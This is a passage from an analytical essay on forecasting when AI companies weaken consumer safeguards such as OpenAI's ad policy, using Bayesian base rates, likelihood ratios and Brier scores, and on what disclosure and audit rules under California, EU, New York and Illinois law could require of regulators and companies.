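OpenAI clearly weakened its ad policy twice, in April and August, during the roughly eight months between its first version and its latest. If we knew that its true rate was 0.25 times a month, the chance of at least one more weakening in the next six months would be 1 − e^(−0.25 × 6), or 78%. But two events are too few to establish the rate that precisely. The true rate might be lower, if the two weakenings happened close together by luck, or it might be higher.

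The usual solution is to average over all the rates that could have produced the record. Joyce (2014) shows how in the lecture notes *A short introduction to Bayesian statistics, part III*. The method assumes that events arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). A *gamma distribution* describes how plausible each rate is, and it needs only two numbers, a count of events *k* and an amount of time *T*.

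Before looking at the record, the forecaster chooses a *prior*, which works like a small amount of imaginary earlier data. Here the prior is one event in four months, so *k* = 1 and *T* = 4. The real data are then simply added on:

*k* = 1 + 2 = 3 events

*T* = 4 + 8 = 12 months

For any known rate *λ*, the chance that nothing happens in the next *t* months is e^(−*λt*). Averaged over the gamma distribution, this becomes

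P(no weakening in *t* months) = (*T* / (*T* + *t*))^*k*

With *t* = 6, the chance of no weakening is (12/18)³, or 0.30, so the chance of at least one is 70%. This is lower than 78% because the average includes some low rates, at which six months without a weakening would not be surprising.

The answer depends heavily on the prior and on which revisions count.

| Prior | Weakenings counted | Chance of at least one more in six months |
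|---|---|---|
| One event in 4 months | April and August | 70% |
| One event in 12 months | April and August | 54% |
| One event in 27 months (Google's rate, including mixed changes) | April and August | 38% |
| One event in 54 months (Google's rate, clear changes only) | April and August | 24% |
| No events in no time | April and August | 67% |
| One event in no time | April and August | 81% |
| One event in 4 months | August only, if April was a correction | 56% |
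| One event in 4 months | April, July and August | 80% |

The two priors with "no time" come from Sevilla and Erdil. The first assumes the forecaster knows nothing about the rate. The second adds one imaginary event, so the formula also works for records with no events. They acknowledge that the added event makes forecasts "aggressive".

The priors based on Google are probably too low, because Google changed its labels much more slowly than OpenAI revises its policy. The prior of one event in four months has the same average rate as OpenAI's record, so a forecaster who chose it after reading the changelog would be using the same evidence twice. The safest course is to write down the prior before reading the changelog, or to publish results for several priors. Any probability from about 50% to 80% seems defensible here.

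Small choices about dates matter less. The eight-month count ends with the November 20 revision, but it should run to the day of the forecast. Using nine months lowers the 70% to 68%.

Two events provide little evidence, whichever prior the forecaster chooses. The calculation above gives a 90% chance that the true rate is between one weakening every 15 months and one every two months. The chance of another within six months is 34% at the lower rate and 96% at the higher. The 70% figure is an average over this range.

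The assumption that safeguards weaken independently and at a constant rate is also partly wrong. OpenAI can lift the ban on a given kind of ad only once, so the rate may fall as it runs out of bans it is willing to lift. Companies also influence one another. If others treat Anthropic's looser policy as an excuse to loosen their own, as GovAI feared, five weakenings at five companies might have a single cause. Counting them as five independent events would make the forecast look much more certain than it is.

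### Adjusting for current signs

Suppose a forecaster then sees a sign that is twice as likely to appear before a weakening as at other times. The simplest way to use it is to convert the probability into odds and double them. The 70% is 19/27 before rounding, so the odds are 19 to 8 in favour. Doubling them gives 38 to 8, which is a probability of 38/46, or about 83%.

The number that multiplies the odds is called a *likelihood ratio*. If the sign appears in 60% of the half-years with a weakening and in 30% of those without one, the ratio is 60/30, or 2. The sign is then absent from 40% of the half-years with a weakening and 70% of the others, so not seeing it multiplies the odds by 40/70, which lowers a forecast of 70% to about 57%. Forecasters who adjust only for the signs they see will make forecasts that become too high over time.

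Nobody has measured these ratios for AI companies, so they are guesses for now, and most should be close to 1. People leave large safety teams so often, for example, that a single departure should hardly change the forecast. Even a ratio of 2 is a strong claim for any of the business signs.

A weakening may not happen even after a company announces it. Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025, but OpenAI delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). A forecaster who in October had put the chance of a launch within six months at 99% would have been badly wrong.

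The easiest mistake is to count related signs twice. Suppose OpenAI's ad revenue jumps and it also hires hundreds of ad salespeople. If each sign has a ratio of 2, multiplying the odds by 4 gives about 90%. But the company probably hired the salespeople because revenue was growing, so the hiring adds little evidence. The right ratio for the hiring is its ratio among cases where revenue has already jumped. If that is only 1.2, the hiring raises the forecast from 83% to 85%.

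A sign may also already be counted in the base rate. OpenAI still writes in its ad policy that it expects "to expand eligible categories over time", but it has announced such plans since the ads began, and those plans led to the weakenings in April and August. Because the base rate includes those weakenings, only a new and more specific plan should raise the forecast above it.

### Forecasting strengthening and reversal

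A forecast of weakening is incomplete on its own, because OpenAI also strengthened its ad policy twice in the same eight months. With the same prior, the chance of at least one more strengthening by June is also 70%. If the two kinds of change were independent, there would be about a 50% chance of both and a 9% chance of neither. The 70% chance of weakening therefore doesn't imply that users will probably end up with less protection.

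Reversals are rarer, and their probability is harder to estimate. OpenAI has not reversed either weakening. The April change has lasted nearly eight months and the August change a little over three, for a combined total of about 11 months without a reversal. The next six months will add another 12, six for each change. Sevilla and Erdil's formula for a record with no events gives the chance of at least one reversal in that time as 1 − 1/(1 + 12/11), or 52%.

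That is much too high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula performs poorly when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. Google partly reversed only one of its six clear or mixed weakenings since 2013, and did so within weeks of a public outcry. OpenAI's changes have already lasted longer than that without one, so a chance of around 5% is more plausible, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

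Forecasters have also tried to predict much larger steps to strengthen safeguards. A 2024 Metaculus question asked whether any of three leading AI companies would declare a safety pause on all its large training runs by the end of 2025, and 85 people together put the chance at 2.5%. The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses described earlier came in 2026, and they might not have counted anyway, since OpenAI's lasted only two weeks and Anthropic delayed a single model. Still, anyone who had read the 2.5% as the chance that AI companies would ever pause would have been surprised that year.

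The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* has a forecast of 10% from 96 people. The site lists highly visible incidents as the main factor that could make such a pledge more likely. This fits the platforms' record, in which the quickest reversals followed public anger.

### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of a forecast is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the weakening happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

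On January 15, 2026, Polymarket's traders put the chance of ads in ChatGPT before March 31 at 37% (Dalal, 2026, *OpenAI Ads Possible In Q1, Polymarket Says*). OpenAI announced the ads the next day, and the question settled as yes. The forecast scores 0.40, worse than a 50% forecast would have, even though people had traded about $603,000 on the question by the time it closed, according to Struct. This suggests that the traders had little idea what OpenAI was about to do. One bad score doesn't show that they were foolish, though, because events with a 37% chance happen more than a third of the time.

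Manifold's question *Which happens first?* covered both weakening and reversal. In February 2026, its traders gave a 70% chance that OpenAI would significantly expand its ads first, 20% that it would remove them first and 10% that Anthropic would put ads in Claude first. On March 26, OpenAI announced its expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which met the question's definition, so the 70% forecast has a squared error of 0.09. But only a handful of people had traded, and adding countries counted as an expansion even if OpenAI's safeguards stayed the same.

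Prices in small prediction markets are weak evidence. Asterisk magazine reports that Kalshi's weekly questions about Covid attracted an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, the price on one of them implied a 3% chance that cases in Germany would exceed a certain level, which they then did. Most questions about a company's policies will interest even fewer traders.

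Forecasters should compare their scores with those of a simple rule, such as always using the base rate. If adjusting for departures and revenue doesn't beat that rule, those signs aren't improving the forecasts. Telling a good forecaster from a mediocre one also takes many questions. Suppose each event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.22. Detecting that difference with the 80% power and 5% significance level used for prompt panels would take about 660 settled questions.

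A forecaster who followed ten assistants, with four safeguards each and a new question about each safeguard every six months, would settle 80 questions a year and need more than eight years to settle enough. Asking every three months would halve the wait, but the answers for a single company tend to move together, so the extra questions would add less information than their number suggests. Adding companies is better, especially ones that have never been in the news.

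## What regulators can require, and when they should act

Outside forecasters have to rely on saved web pages, leaks and their own tests. Regulators can make companies supply better evidence. California and the EU already do so for the most advanced AI models, and New York and Illinois will follow. But these rules concern severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Changes to ads, data settings and health advice fall mostly under other laws, which do little to reveal gradual weakening of safeguards.

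### What companies must disclose when a framework changes

Under California's SB 53, a large AI developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the company is the first to judge whether a change counts.

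In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. According to the full text, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must add a changelog to every updated framework, "describing how and why" it changed, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted version within five business days of confirming it. They have to publish only a summary, and only where necessary.

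| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What a company must disclose after a change |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | New text and justification, to the public within 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | New text and changelog, to the AI Office within five business days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | The same as in California |
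| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with the main duties starting in 2028 | The same as in California, plus a yearly audit report |

The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) is worded almost identically to California's. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets January 1, 2028 as the start date for both the framework duty and the audits.

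The Illinois auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An audit of this kind will catch broken promises more easily than weakened ones. Microsoft, for example, now promises to discuss its framework every twelve months instead of every six. If it does, an auditor working from the current text will find that it complied. The auditor can also check whether the company justified the change, but only if the change was material.

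All these deadlines fall after the change, so the rules help outsiders notice a weakening but not prevent it. They may not help much with noticing it either. Zhu compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect and found that, on the strict reading, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes before and 67% after. The comparison covers only three revisions from before and five from after, so it doesn't show that the law made disclosure worse, but there is no sign yet of improvement.

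### Why ads, data defaults and health advice fall outside these rules

The Illinois act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Suppose an assistant stops telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance, and 60 of them die at home over a year. Those deaths would not meet the definition, because they are separate incidents and the assistant did none of the listed things.

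Whistleblower protection has a similar limit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to any employee who files a report. But the act covers only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who learns that the company has quietly raised the threshold for rejecting scam ads would probably not be covered.

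Other laws apply to these safeguards.

| Safeguard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ad labels and placement | FTC Act and state consumer-protection laws | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the Digital Services Act for platforms it covers |
| Data defaults | FTC Act and state privacy laws | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Health warnings and responses to self-harm | FTC Act, state chatbot laws and lawsuits over injuries | Consumer and product liability law, and the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation |

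The FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, but a company can usually loosen its own rules if it is truthful about the change. OpenAI announced in its changelog that it had narrowed its block on ads near medical advice, which would make a deception case hard to win. A case based on its launch post would be stronger, because the post still states that ads are kept away from health topics, though OpenAI could reply that this described only the first test. The FTC has sometimes required more than truthfulness, and its 2012 order made Facebook get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. But such an order binds only one company, and the FTC's letters about ad labels set no measurable minimum.

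EU law is stricter about defaults. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and its default settings must limit processing to what each purpose requires. A company that turned on a new use of people's conversations by default would therefore have to justify both the default and the way it announced the change.

Chatbot laws come closest to covering what assistants tell vulnerable people. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). One of them, SB 243, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York adopted a similar rule through a budget bill (New York State Senate). Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion depends on each law's definition, and neither law would stop an assistant from dropping its advice to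 see a doctor about a rash. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes other state bills on mental health treatment and automated decisions. HB 4705, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, proposed to hold large chatbot providers to the same incident reporting rules as AI developers and to require child protection plans.

### Five requirements that would reveal gradual weakening

Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. Microsoft would then have had to write something like "Framework discussions: every six months before, every twelve months now, weaker". Some evidence suggests this would help, though it comes from only eight revisions. Companies that listed more separate items left fewer changes unidentified (a rank correlation of −0.58), while longer accounts helped less (−0.24). Zhu would accept a redline instead,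 but a company could hide one important edit among 300 trivial ones, so I think regulators should require both. The same duty would be useful for advertising, privacy and usage policies.

**Standing access for testers.** The EU Code already requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safety measures. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its conditions, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But this access is for studying systemic risks, and a company can provide it through an API, where answers may differ from those in the app. A rule for consumer assistants should require access to the app, to free accounts with ads, and to old models for a few months after they are replaced.

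Before releasing a model, signatories must also send the AI Office a report with the system prompt and a list of topics on which the model should refuse instructions. Outsiders would find this information very useful. The office could compare successive reports to see when a topic disappears from the list.

Regulators should probably start by requiring companies to keep old versions of their frameworks online, because this costs almost nothing and every other comparison depends on having them. Signatories of the EU Code must keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model's release, and California requires companies to keep the unredacted text of redacted documents for five years. Neither rule requires a company to leave its old framework online, where the public could compare it with the new one.

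**Advance notice of changed defaults.** Notice is of limited use if people can't refuse the change. Open Terms Archive found that Facebook gave more than two months' notice, by email and in the app, before it began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads, but offered no opt-out. When LinkedIn began using members' data to train AI, it let them opt out but did not announce the change, even in its policy document. A better rule would require 30 days' direct notice and let existing users keep their old setting unless they choose the new one.

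**Reports of how often ads appear.** Every quarter, OpenAI could publish the share of conversations that included an ad, broken down by topic. Outsiders can't measure this well because they don't know what people ask. The figure for sensitive topics would still depend on OpenAI's system for recognising them. If 2% of a billion conversations involved serious distress and the system missed 5% of those, ads could appear in a million conversations that OpenAI wouldn't report as sensitive. An auditor should therefore check a random sample of conversations by hand, with names and other identifying details removed.

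### Objections to these requirements

The most obvious objection is cost, which applies mainly to audits. Illinois limited its audits to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that when people asked whether enough auditors existed, the lawmaker Daniel Didech pointed to small specialist firms and large accounting firms. Lawmakers still moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028. Listing changes is much cheaper, since software can mark the edits in seconds and the company's lawyers have presumably already read them.

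Regulators may find it harder to pay for their side of the work. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office had excellent but too few staff, that they faced constant deadlines, and that nobody was assigned to follow the latest AI developments. An office like that could receive every framework within five days and never compare it with the previous one. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), New York will require large developers to help fund its oversight office, which may ease the problem there.

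Requiring companies to label changes as weaker could also discourage good changes. A company that expects bad headlines might keep a rule that is too broad, as OpenAI's original block on ads near health topics probably was. Companies should therefore have to report a change but not ask permission for it, and they should be able to publish their evidence that it is a correction. Regulators could review changes more closely only when the total change since a fixed date is large, as the FDA recommends for medical devices.

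I worry more that companies will make vaguer promises. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the company can be penalised for breaking any precise commitment it makes there. A company that promises only "appropriate" measures runs little risk of a penalty and has little to list. Without some minimum standard, disclosure laws may therefore favour the companies that promise least. The EU Code partly deals with this by requiring measurable risk tiers. A New York bill introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes in May 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would set minimum standards for frameworks.

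Companies may also improve whatever regulators measure and neglect the rest. If a regulator counts ads in conversations labelled "health", a company can apply that label to fewer conversations. If the regulator runs tests from accounts the company recognises, the company can treat those accounts more carefully. Regulators can make this harder by keeping test questions secret, using anonymous accounts and occasionally changing what they measure, although some measures have to stay fixed to show a trend.

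### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a regulator has a warning sign that appears in 80% of the quarters in which a company weakens a safeguard, and in 10% of those in which it doesn't. How much the regulator should trust the sign depends on how often companies weaken safeguards.

| In 1,000 company-quarters | Weakenings in 20% of quarters | Weakenings in 5% of quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters with a weakening | 200 | 50 |
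| Correct alarms (80% of these) | 160 | 40 |
| Quarters without a weakening | 800 | 950 |
| False alarms (10% of these) | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 160 of 240, or 67% | 40 of 135, or 30% |

The sign is equally accurate in both columns, but when weakenings are rare, more quarters pass without one, and any of those quarters can produce a false alarm. For a policy that changes as fast as OpenAI's advertising rules, the alarm would be even more reliable. With a prior of one event in four months, the chance of another weakening in the next quarter is about 49%, and an alarm would be right 88% of the time.

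No known business sign is this good. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of quarters with a weakening and 30% of the others. When it appears, it would be right 33% of the time if weakenings occur in 20% of quarters, and just under 10% of the time if they occur in 5%. A prompt panel can do much better, because testers can choose how many questions to ask. If a panel detects 80% of weakenings and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other quarters, its alarms would be right 80% of the time at the higher rate of weakening and 46% at the lower.

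### Matching the response to the confidence

A regulator can act on weak evidence if acting costs little. Let *b* be the benefit of a response when a safeguard really has weakened, and *c* the harm it does when nothing has. The response is worthwhile if the probability of a weakening is above

*c* / (*b* + *c*)

The values below are illustrative, and regulators would have to choose their own.

| Response | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Worthwhile above |
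|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the company | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Audit | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Order to change the product | 1 | 9 | 90% |

If weakenings occur in 5% of quarters, the 80% alarm implies a 30% probability of a weakening, which is enough to justify questioning the company but not auditing it. The regulator could ask for a copy of the relevant policy with the changes marked, data on ads shown near health questions, or the reason a default was changed. The FTC used its power to demand information this way in September 2025, when it asked seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how their chatbots affect children.

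While it waits for the company's answer, the regulator could run a prompt panel. If the panel's errors are unrelated to those of the first alarm, a positive result would raise the probability from 30% to 87%, and a negative one would lower it to about 8%. A positive result would justify an audit, and a negative one would be a good reason to drop the matter unless the company's answer raised new concerns.

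The Illinois audits don't fit this sequence well, because they take place once a year whether or not anything looks wrong. Regulators who saw a warning sign in February might have to wait for the next audit, which would cover only the severe-risk rules. It would be more useful if they could order a short audit of one safeguard. The audit could examine, for example, the confidence level at which OpenAI rejects an ad, or a sample of conversations in which its systems failed to detect distress.

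Regulators need more than a high probability that a company weakened a safeguard before they order it to reverse the change, because many weakenings are legal. OpenAI broke no published rule when it allowed legal ads in August, so even certainty that the change happened would not justify an order. The regulator also has to show that the company broke the law, for example by misleading users or failing to publish a required justification. In Illinois, the attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois act. In the EU, the Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview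 of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Regulators can reasonably issue a temporary order with less confidence than they would need for a permanent one. Suppose a company plans to turn on a new use of people's conversations by default. A 30-day delay would cost the company some revenue, but data that has already gone to advertisers is hard to get back. A delay would be harder to justify for a change that the company can easily undo, such as a new ad label.

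Regulators should also publish how each alarm turned out, including the false ones, so that measured rates can replace the invented 80% and 10%.
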